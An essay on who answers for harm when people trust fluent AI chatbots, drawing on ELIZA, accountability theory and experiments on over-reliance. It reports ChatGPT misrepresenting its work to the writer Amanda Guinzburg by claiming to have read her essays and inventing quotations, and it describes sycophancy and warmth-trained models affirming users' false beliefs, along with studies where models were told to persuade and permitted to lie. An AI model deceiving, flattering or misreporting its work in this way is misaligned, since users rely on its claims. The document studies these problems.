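# Who is responsible when people trust an AI because it sounds as if it understands

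## Why fluent language passes for understanding, and what it means to answer for it

People ask AI chatbots about their health, money, legal troubles and holidays, and the chatbots answer in ordinary language that reads as if a well-informed person had written it. Many users take this as a sign that the advice is sound, and often it is. When it is not, and someone loses money or falls ill, responsibility for the harm might fall on the company that built the chatbot, the business that put it on a website, the professional who passed its words on, or the person who believed them.

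The harm can be ordinary. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a trekking guide in Peru, met two tourists who planned to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". No such canyon exists, and the name joins two places that have nothing to do with the description on the tourists' phones. According to ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*, they had spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road, with no guide and nowhere to go. Gongora Meza recalled a screenshot "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives". This is the guide's explanation of why they believed it, not their own, but the prose was probably all they had to go on.

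Many people rely on chatbots in this way. In a survey of UK adults by the comparison service Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 43 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, and 48 per cent of those trusted the advice at least as much as a friend's or relative's. Some 18 per cent of adults had acted on such advice without a second opinion. Among AI users, 23 per cent said that wrong advice had caused them a real problem. These are rough figures from a commercial survey, and respondents judged for themselves what counted as a problem. A fair comparison would also require data on how often friends and relatives give harmful advice.

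### Why good talk is usually good evidence

It is reasonable to trust people who talk like experts, because talking that way is hard for anyone who isn't one. A person who can discuss drug doses in the right terms, and who mentions the exception before anyone asks, has probably spent years around medicine. Con artists can imitate experts, but they have to work at it. A chatbot has learned from written text to sound like all kinds of professionals, and it can do so just as easily when its answer is wrong. Fluency and competence are still linked to some extent, since a model that writes better than its predecessor generally gets more facts right too. But a user deals with one answer at a time, and among a single chatbot's answers, polish is a poor guide to which ones are good.

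People can also question each other. A hiker can ask a friend when the friend last walked through that canyon, and a bluffer soon runs out of detail. A chatbot can keep supplying detail for as long as it is questioned. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, retell a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. When Guinzburg asked how it would know which were best, ChatGPT replied that it would read them as an editor would. It then praised an essay as "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. When asked whether it was really reading, it replied that it had read every word and, as proof, quoted lines that Guinzburg had never written.

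The same process generated both the claim Guinzburg was questioning and each reply, so asking further questions produced more invention. The questioning worked in the end only because Guinzburg knew the essays, while the tourists in Peru had no comparable knowledge to check against.

Human advisers also stand to lose something if their advice is bad. A guide who sends clients to imaginary canyons stops getting clients, and a doctor can lose the right to practise. *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (Maeda and Quan-Haase, 2024) compares chatbots with the media figures to whom audiences form one-sided attachments. It suggests that a chatbot is more like a fictional character than a celebrity, because a celebrity has a stake in keeping fans' trust. The company behind the chatbot does have a reputation, which a long enough run of errors will damage, but a single invented canyon won't.

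Maeda and Quan-Haase also list the features that make a chatbot seem like a conversation partner: it uses "I", takes turns, paraphrases the user's words, asks follow-up questions and offers encouragement. They argue that these features shift attention from whether the information is true to whether the speaker seems friendly. They built this framework from earlier literature and offer it for others to test.

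People learn how far to trust most machines by checking their results. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates when it will finish. Its owner compares the prediction with the clock over many washes and learns to discount it. The owner's trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how often the machine is right. Much of what people ask a chatbot is harder to check. Someone who asks whether a mole looks harmless may not find out for years. Economists call such a service a credence good, because buyers cannot judge its quality directly. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) draws on work by Biermann and colleagues to argue that users of algorithmic advice therefore rely on the cues they can see, such as fluent language and a confident tone.

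Lack and colleagues add that fewer than 1 per cent of people who get an AI summary in Google search click through to the source to check it. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because many searches are too trivial to be worth checking.

In its most extreme form, this habit leads users to stop weighing the evidence at all. A source has epistemic authority for people who accept its word in place of their own assessment. Lack and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. In the milder version, it is reasonable to defer to someone more likely than oneself to reach the right conclusion. In the stricter version, the "pre-emption thesis", the authority's word replaces the other evidence rather than adding to it. Patients treat doctors this way, and they have good reason to do so.

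On this view, humanlike language alone would not give a chatbot the same standing. People accept that strangers can think, but they don't ask a random stranger to calculate a dose. Lack and colleagues argue that a chatbot's humanlike manner makes it seem like something people could defer to, and that people do defer to it because they also believe it knows more than they do. They present this as an argument, not an experimental result, and call part of their evidence anecdotal.

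They would still allow a chatbot some authority when the user understands what the program does and does not do. Their example is a researcher who has it summarise articles already chosen and knows that the summary needs checking against the originals. This seems too strict as a general condition, because patients rely on a doctor's licence, and on a tribunal that can revoke it, without understanding how the doctor arrives at a diagnosis.

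### ELIZA

Users credited computers with understanding long before the machines could do much. IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot* dates the first case to 1964 to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that held typed conversations. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence using a template and reassembled the pieces using a rule. Given "It seems that you hate me", the template isolated the text between "you" and "me", whatever it was, and the rule put that text after a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

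ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with appearing to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Users likewise supplied the insight themselves and credited the program with it. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. A year later he described how his secretary had asked him to leave the room a few moments into a conversation with the program. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" that people under the illusion that a program understood them might also think its judgement worth believing.

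Weizenbaum gave no counts, so nobody can say how common these reactions were. He had not set out to produce them. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and did not intend to invent the chatbot. Users could misjudge what ELIZA was, but it was fairly harmless because it mostly asked questions and gave them hardly any advice to follow.

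### How a present-day chatbot writes

The part of a modern chatbot that writes is a language model, and it works in very small steps. It takes the text so far, including the user's question, and calculates how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. Bertina and Shakeri describe the quantity it calculates as a conditional probability:

P(next token | all tokens so far, θ)

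Here θ stands for the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An answer of ordinary length takes several hundred repetitions.

The developer first adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts existing text well. This produces fluent prose but not a dependable assistant. In a later stage, human raters compare sample answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. This later stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

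Raters can only reward what they notice, so a rater who doesn't know the subject may prefer a convincing wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Stone and Stojnić connect this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. They cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that many chatbots gave warmer feedback on work the user was invested in, often abandoned correct answers when challenged, and repeated users' mistaken assumptions. Raters without expertise often preferred a response that supported a mistaken user to one that disappointed the user.

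Many chatbots now also search the web before answering. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result, which rewards correct answers whether or not they please anyone. A computer can't check an answer about whether to leave a job or which rash to worry about, so training on such questions still has to use people's approval as a substitute for correctness.

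### Whether models understand

Researchers disagree about whether a system that works this way understands what it writes. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became a slogan for sceptics. They meant that the systems combine words by statistical pattern without reference to meaning. Maeda and Quan-Haase follow a related argument by Bender and Koller that meaning depends on a relation between words and something outside language, and that a chatbot handles the words without that relation. Bertina and Shakeri go further and deny that a model has any explicit representation of the world, itself or the person it is writing to.

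The other side can start from Weizenbaum, who thought the test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what a speaker tells it, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA failed that test completely, but current models pass it on many subjects. A sceptic may reply that valid conclusions are not enough, but then has to explain what is missing and why that should matter to someone who only wants good advice. Some philosophers, including Cappelen and Dever, think chatbots give philosophers reason to rebuild theories of language that took human speakers as the model.

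Stone and Stojnić think no rebuilding is necessary. They separate the sentence from the system that produced it. If a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is true and has its ordinary meaning, because meaning rests largely on the conventions of a shared language. That doesn't show whether the chatbot has a mind. A sentence has to mean something before it can be false, so Guinzburg could show that ChatGPT's claims were false only because its sentences meant what they appeared to mean.

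We can decide who answers for an AI's bad advice without settling whether the AI understands what it says. A false statement about a drug does the same damage either way. If the model understands nothing, it is a product, and the people who make and supply products answer for them. If it understands a great deal, it is in something like the position of an employee, and employers answer to customers for what their employees tell them. Responsibility falls on people and companies in both cases, because a chatbot has no money to pay compensation with and no licence to lose. Knowing that a model understands a subject also wouldn't tell a user which of its answers to believe, since people who understand a subject still make mistakes about it.

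The models of 2026 are very capable. In many technical fields the best of them match trained specialists or do better, and much of their everyday advice is good. It was often good before that, too. Stone and Stojnić quote the columnist Ezra Klein, who in 2025 asked GPT-5 for camps that could take his children on two odd days. It found almost a dozen, all of them real, and the children ended up at one of them. In a study that Bertina and Shakeri describe, participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns with the columnists' own. They rated ChatGPT's as more balanced, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall, although they still said they would rather take their own problems to a human. (The study measured what readers thought of the advice, not what happened to anyone who took it.)

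Klein's camps and the Peruvian canyon would have looked much the same on a screen, and better models do not simply remove that difficulty. A user whose chatbot is wrong one time in three soon learns to check its answers. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, checking feels like a waste of effort. But a user who asks ten questions a week and acts on every reply will still act on about five wrong answers a year, without knowing which five. Over-reliance, which means following advice more often than its accuracy justifies, is an easy habit to form with an adviser that is nearly always right.

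### Responsibility, accountability and liability

English speakers use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" almost interchangeably, but the differences matter here. Suppose a hotel receptionist carelessly gives a guest the wrong train time and the guest misses a flight. The receptionist is responsible, because the outcome can fairly be put down to their carelessness. The receptionist is also accountable to the manager, who can ask what happened and issue a warning. But if the law gives the guest a claim for the price of a new ticket, the hotel will probably be liable, meaning it has the legal duty to pay, even if the manager did nothing wrong.

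The definition of accountability that best fits chatbots comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body such as a court, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

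For Bovens, an actor is accountable to a forum only if the forum could bring about some consequence, though it need not punish anyone. Otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He also excludes information that an organisation gives to the public at large, because no particular body is then in a position to question it. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a companion paper by Bovens, separates this arrangement from accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an official who is open and fair. An AI company could deserve praise for publishing every test it runs and still not have to answer to anyone.

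A chatbot can sound as if it is answering for its mistakes without doing so. When Guinzburg confronted ChatGPT with the invented quotations, it replied, "I owe you a full, honest response here", and explained which links it could and could not open. That explanation was also misleading, because it implied that ChatGPT had read some of the essays, and ChatGPT could not have faced consequences whatever explanation it gave.

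Bovens wrote about public bodies, which often have standing duties to report to ministers, auditors and parliaments. A private company may not have to explain a particular failure until somebody sues or a regulator writes. With that difference in mind, his definition yields five questions to ask whenever a chatbot's advice has done harm:

1. Whose conduct put this advice in front of this person?
2. Who can call that party to account?
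3. What does the party have to explain, and do the records exist that would let it do so?
4. By what standard will the forum judge the conduct?
5. What can happen to the party as a result?

The first of these is often hard to get past. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the organisation as a whole to account, without asking which official was at fault. Disciplinary tribunals instead examine what an individual doctor or lawyer did.

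Four main parties are involved when people trust a chatbot. The developer builds the model or the chatbot and has the most control over how it sounds, including how confident. The deployer is an organisation that offers a chatbot to its own customers or staff, as a bank might on its website, and decides what subjects it will cover. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT directly to the public. A professional user, such as a lawyer or a doctor, consults a chatbot for work that other people depend on, and already owes those people a duty of care. Members of the public ask on their own behalf and usually lack the training to check the answer, though they can still be careless about acting on it.

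Bertina and Shakeri conclude that responsibility for a chatbot's advice is spread among designers, service providers, regulators and users, so that no single party clearly holds it. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when no one is responsible at all. It is a serious worry that this might happen here, but the spread of responsibility alone does not prove it. When a building collapses, courts still try to determine who is liable, even though the architect, the contractor and the owner all had a part in the building.

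In the case of the Peruvian canyon, the second of the five questions is hard to answer. The actor is presumably the developer of whichever chatbot the tourists used, since neither account of the episode mentions a travel agency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, lists the case in its public monitor of AI incidents as *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025), but a listing doesn't oblige anyone to explain anything. A court could, but few people would go to court over $160. Without a forum, the developer doesn't have to explain to anyone how its chatbot came up with the canyon, and the tourists bear the cost.

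## An experiment with an assistant that was always wrong

The tourists in Peru learned that their chatbot was wrong when they reached a rural road and there was no canyon. Most bad advice takes longer to discover, so it matters whether people can sense, over several conversations, that an adviser is unreliable. If they can, a user who keeps following a bad chatbot has ignored a warning and is easier to blame.

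In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with just over 1,000 people. They preregistered all four, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before analysing any data.

### Thirty puzzles and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers. Fifteen were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard. One was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. The correct answer is that it goes down. Another was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. They also rated their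 confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. In the first experiment they got 49 per cent right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window. They had up to five minutes for each conversation but usually took about a minute. The adviser was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. For each question, the researchers gave the model an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and said it could lie. They warned participants in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct. After each conversation, participants answered the question again.

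The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. A "helpful" assistant defended the right answer in all four, a "mixed" one in two and an "unhelpful" one in none. Every assistant agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not tell which type they had from how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others got no feedback.

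### What feedback changed

In the first experiment, all 123 participants, psychology undergraduates at an American university, received feedback. Their last conversation was about a question on which they had felt very unsure. After a helpful record, 95 per cent switched to the assistant's answer, compared with 80 per cent after a mixed record and 61 per cent after an unhelpful one. The participants in the last group had just watched the assistant get four questions wrong in a row, and they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. People who feel very unsure change their minds easily, but 61 per cent is still well above the 40 per cent that the researchers estimated would have switched by chance.

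The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. The switching rates were 90 per cent for the helpful assistant, 88 for the mixed one and 89 for the unhelpful one, so the assistant's record made no difference.

For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. To make the last question much harder to get wrong, they used the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer without reasons.

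| Share who gave up a correct answer for the assistant's wrong one | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, participants learned to distrust the unhelpful assistant and trust the helpful one. In this last conversation, that trust in the helpful assistant led 67 per cent of them into a mistake. It would be harsh to call them careless, since the assistant had been right all four times before. Calibrated trust protects people from bad advisers, but they can still be misled when a usually reliable adviser makes a mistake.

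Without feedback, 48 per cent of participants switched with the assistant that was always wrong and 38 per cent with the other, but the difference is not statistically significant. With only 97 people in the two groups combined, a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in three even if the assistant's record had no effect. The result gives no sign that participants could tell the assistants apart. Both figures are far above the roughly 3 per cent who would have switched by chance.

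Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers "starts high and is lost rather than gained". The second experiment fits this conclusion well, because people followed the assistant about nine times in ten without ever learning whether it had been right. The third fits less well, because the helpful assistant persuaded 67 per cent of participants who had seen its successes confirmed and only 38 per cent of those who hadn't. This suggests that a good record does increase trust when people have firm views of their own.

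Overall, conversations persuaded 42 per cent of people, while hints persuaded 17 per cent. But when participants received feedback, a good record made bare hints more persuasive too, and the researchers found no significant difference between the size of that benefit for hints and for conversations. People may treat an adviser's record much as they treat the record of a washing machine that shows the wrong finishing time. On this reading, a fluent argument makes advice more persuasive whatever the adviser's record.

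### When the truth had an advantage

Users might not need feedback if false arguments were less convincing than true ones. Across the first conversations of all four experiments and the last conversations of the first, second and fourth, the AI persuaded 81 per cent of people who disagreed with it when it defended the right answer and 71 per cent when it defended the wrong one. The gap was about one percentage point among people who were initially 50 per cent confident and about 17 points among those who were initially 90 per cent confident.

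The advantage came almost entirely from people who were confident and correct, and who could find the flaws in a bad argument. Some wrong answers are also hard to defend under questioning. When the AI had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, it gave up in 54 per cent of conversations. The advantage disappeared when people were given only bare hints, which they could not question.

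This is limited protection, because people mostly ask for advice about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide, since 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. In the second experiment, participants often rejected the unhelpful assistant's false claims in the early conversations, but still followed it in the last one as readily as others followed the helpful assistant. They seem to have trusted themselves enough to keep their own answers, but not enough to conclude that the assistant was bad.

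*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, and participants rated a model that promoted the theory as more informative than one that debunked it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Participants had trouble noticing when a model was misleading them, but whoever builds or configures a chatbot can evidently do a good deal to prevent this.

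### AI advisers and human ones

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, decision-makers followed the AI 83 per cent of the time and humans 65 per cent. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser and decision-maker agreed from the start. In first conversations where the two disagreed, the gap was wider, at 83 per cent for the AI and 50 per cent for humans.

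The human advisers were other participants, who knew no more about the puzzles than the people they advised, and about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. Even when they defended a correct answer, 35 per cent of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5 per cent of GPT-5's. One told a decision-maker that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over an expert such as a doctor.

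The experiment also doesn't show that people trust an adviser just because it is a machine. The researchers did not tell participants whether the adviser was a person or a program. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was a program. Those who talked to a human were about evenly split, and the ones who thought they were talking to an AI were about as easy to persuade as the rest. GPT-5's lead over the humans probably came from what it wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as theirs and used far more mathematics.

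A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, decision-makers followed GPT-5's advice 90 per cent of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 55 per cent if it had been right in two. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Feedback about the AI's errors therefore greatly reduced its lead over human advisers.

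In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Human advisers with an incentive to try harder also swayed people, but significantly less. The chatbot was just as influential when participants read that a bank had provided it and had an interest in what they chose, which suggests that disclosure alone may not solve the problem.

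### Flattery, and who resisted

Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with success, and flattery had one of the clearest links. With other tactics held constant, the odds that the AI would win someone over were about 1.8 times as high in conversations where it complimented the person's intelligence or reasoning. For misleading statements, the figure was about 1.6. Because an AI might also flatter people who are already coming round, the researchers looked separately at its opening messages and found a stronger link. This is still only a correlation, and experiments that deliberately vary an assistant's tone are a better test of whether flattery persuades people. Flattery isn't essential, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive while flattering people in 8 per cent of conversations, against 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

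People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted the AI best, although the effect was modest. Participants who had studied physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right, but the AI talked them out of their answers just as easily.

Even participants who knew that the assistant was unreliable couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, those with the unhelpful assistant thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The explanation was in the instructions the researchers had written, which participants couldn't see. Users of a commercial chatbot can't see its instructions either, and a court or regulator would need access to such records to find out whose conduct led to the bad advice.

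### The cost of trusting the wrong adviser

A short formula gives an idea of what uncalibrated trust costs:

accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × p

Here f is how often the user follows the advice, a is how often the advice is right, and p is how often the user would be right alone. A hypothetical user gets 60 per cent of questions right alone and follows advice half the time. With an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, the user scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 75 per cent, which is 15 points higher than alone. With an assistant that is right 20 per cent of the time, the score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 40 per cent, which is 20 points lower than alone.

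Following advice more often helps when a is higher than p and hurts when it is lower. Suppose the same user had feedback and learned to follow the good assistant 90 per cent of the time and the bad one 10 per cent. The user would then score 87 per cent with the good assistant and 56 per cent with the bad one, so the bad assistant would do little damage.

The formula assumes that whether the user follows a piece of advice is independent of whether the advice is right and of whether the user would have got the question right alone. Real people break this assumption to some extent, as when participants who were confident and correct resisted false claims.

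An experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, provides a rough check of the formula. They gave 359 people seven trick questions and let about two-thirds of them consult ChatGPT, which was set up to give the right answer to some questions and a confident wrong answer to others, at random. People without the chatbot got 46 per cent right. People with it consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 80 per cent. With f calculated separately for right and wrong answers, the formula predicts scores of about 73 per cent when the chatbot was right and 27 per cent when it was wrong. The actual scores were 71 and 31.5 per cent. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

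Nave, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), wants AI that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Matching f to an assistant's overall record would not be enough. Users would have to tell which individual answers are good, which the participants in these experiments could only partly do.

### Puzzles and real decisions

Without feedback, 48 per cent followed the unhelpful assistant, but this figure does not estimate how often chatbots mislead people, because the researchers told the models to argue for wrong answers. An ordinary chatbot's errors are usually accidental and scattered among many good answers. The rules also barred participants from looking anything up. The five conversations took place in one sitting, whereas people who use the same chatbot for months may learn its weaknesses or stop checking it altogether.

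Participants also had little reason to care about a rock in a canoe, and Jones and colleagues paid them nothing extra for right answers. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. Because they received both pay and feedback, we can't tell which raised the rejection rate. Even with both, participants who consulted the chatbot accepted most of its wrong answers.

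*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to the advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent. The incentive was only a few cents, and people may check more carefully when a diagnosis or a pension is at stake. Trials of health advice come closer to testing that.

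### Where feedback comes quickly

The feedback in these experiments was immediate, certain and free, and few fields of advice offer anything like it. Programming often does, since broken code tends to fail as soon as someone runs it, although a security flaw can stay hidden for years. It is also easy to check directions to a railway station by walking there, or a recipe by cooking it.

Jones and colleagues point out that advice about savings, diet or a career may take years to prove right or wrong. The outcome can also be hard to interpret, because a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot that helped write it. Advice about a quarrel with a sister may never prove clearly right or wrong. Sometimes a check is quick, but the user has to think of making it. A lawyer, for example, can look up a court case in minutes to see whether it exists.

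Companies have much better information than users. A developer can test a chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers, and a deployer can check what its chatbot tells customers against its own policies. Users decide how often to follow the advice, but in many fields only the company can measure how often it is right. That weakens the argument that users should have known better, except where they had a clear warning or an easy way to check.

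## Experiments that change how an assistant talks

Companies can measure how often a chatbot is right. They also decide whether it has a name, how friendly it is, how readily it admits doubt, whether it shows its reasoning and what warnings accompany its answers. Researchers can vary these features to find out which ones affect trust. Some that critics worry about have little effect, and one that users like makes the answers worse.

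### A name, a face and a friendly tone

Critics of humanlike chatbots often worry that people will attribute human qualities such as knowledge or feeling to them (anthropomorphism), and that this will lead to misplaced trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,500 people in ten countries.

In the first study, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, knowing that it was a chatbot. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it as humanlike and 75 per cent as conscious. But when asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot grasped their point of view (24 per cent) and how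 fast it replied (22.5 per cent). People who rate a chatbot as conscious may not mean much by it.

The second study randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of the chatbot. The most machinelike had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual tone. The most humanlike was called Alex, or a local equivalent, and had a human emoji. It wrote informally and at varying speeds, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Of the other two versions, one had a humanlike design and a factual tone, and the other had a robot design and a friendly tone. Users rated the most humanlike version about 0.4 points higher than the most machinelike on a five-point scale of humanlikeness.

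The researchers measured trust with a game that had money at stake, in which participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. Participants entrusted practically the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the most machinelike one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.2, which researchers usually call small. But the humanlike version led people to send more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

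These averages combine countries with different results. Brazilians reported more trust in AI after using a humanlike version. Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had the human name and informal style without the extra warmth. These country results are tentative because only about 100 people used each version in each country.

A chatbot has few chances to mislead anyone in a chat about food, and handing over points in a game is different from believing a claim about a drug. But participants also rated the humanlike versions no more intelligent or competent than the machinelike one, and people presumably care about competence when they take advice. This fits Lack and colleagues' view that a human manner alone does not give a chatbot authority.

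Warmth had more effect in a smaller experiment. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 115 people hold more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Participants rated chatbots as more trustworthy and useful when the chatbots were warm or seemed to grasp what the user was thinking. The effects were stronger on personal subjects such as relationships. Each participant could compare friendly chatbots with cool ones, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants met only one version. Neither experiment separately tested the use of "I", one of the humanlike features that Maeda and Quan-Haase list.

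In the puzzle experiments, flattery was linked with persuasion but was not clearly its cause. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a donation experiment in which participants talked to a language model, talked to a human adviser or got no advice. The three groups' final donations did not differ. Human and AI advisers who agreed more with the participant came across as less manipulative, which suggests that people are less likely to suspect an adviser who agrees with them. The experiment doesn't settle whether flattery persuades, because the researchers did not assign it at random.

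### What warmth does to the answers

A friendly manner can also change the advice an assistant gives. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote every chatbot reply in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They further trained each of five language models on these replies, then gave the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

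The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training added 7.4 percentage points to the error rate on average, and 8.6 points on the medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models confirm that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

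The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so the training had not damaged them generally. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on curt, unemotional versions of the same conversations. The change in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further training alone probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The researchers suspect that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, and that a model learns both habits together.

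Combined with the cross-country experiment, this result suggests a different danger from the one critics usually describe. If a warm chatbot is wrong more often than a cool one, people who trust both equally will over-rely on the warm one more, without behaving any differently.

Businesses that deploy a chatbot can cause this problem too, because they usually write the instructions that set its tone. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to training it to be warm, though weaker and less consistent. In the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), such instructions raised errors by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated mistaken beliefs.

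All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at combining warmth with accuracy. The study also had no human users, so it can't show how many people would have believed the extra errors.

Users have good reasons to want warmth. *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 people in China who had used chatbots for advice about their type 2 diabetes. Respondents scored the chatbots at 9.05 out of 10 for convenience but only 5.1 for psychological support, and described the replies to their anxiety as robotic. A musician in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) said that a chatbot reminded her of her good qualities and seemed invested in her growth. A blunt chatbot might get more facts right but give less comfort to someone with a frightening diagnosis.

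### Confident and hedged wording

Readers also judge an answer by how sure it sounds. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates this internal confidence from the confidence the model's words express and the confidence a reader takes from them. Ideally, all three would match. If a model gave an answer a probability of 70 per cent, and such answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, its wording would leave the reader about 70 per cent sure.

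People's confidence in a language model's answers often doesn't match the model's own confidence. Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the two in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were, according to a summary by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

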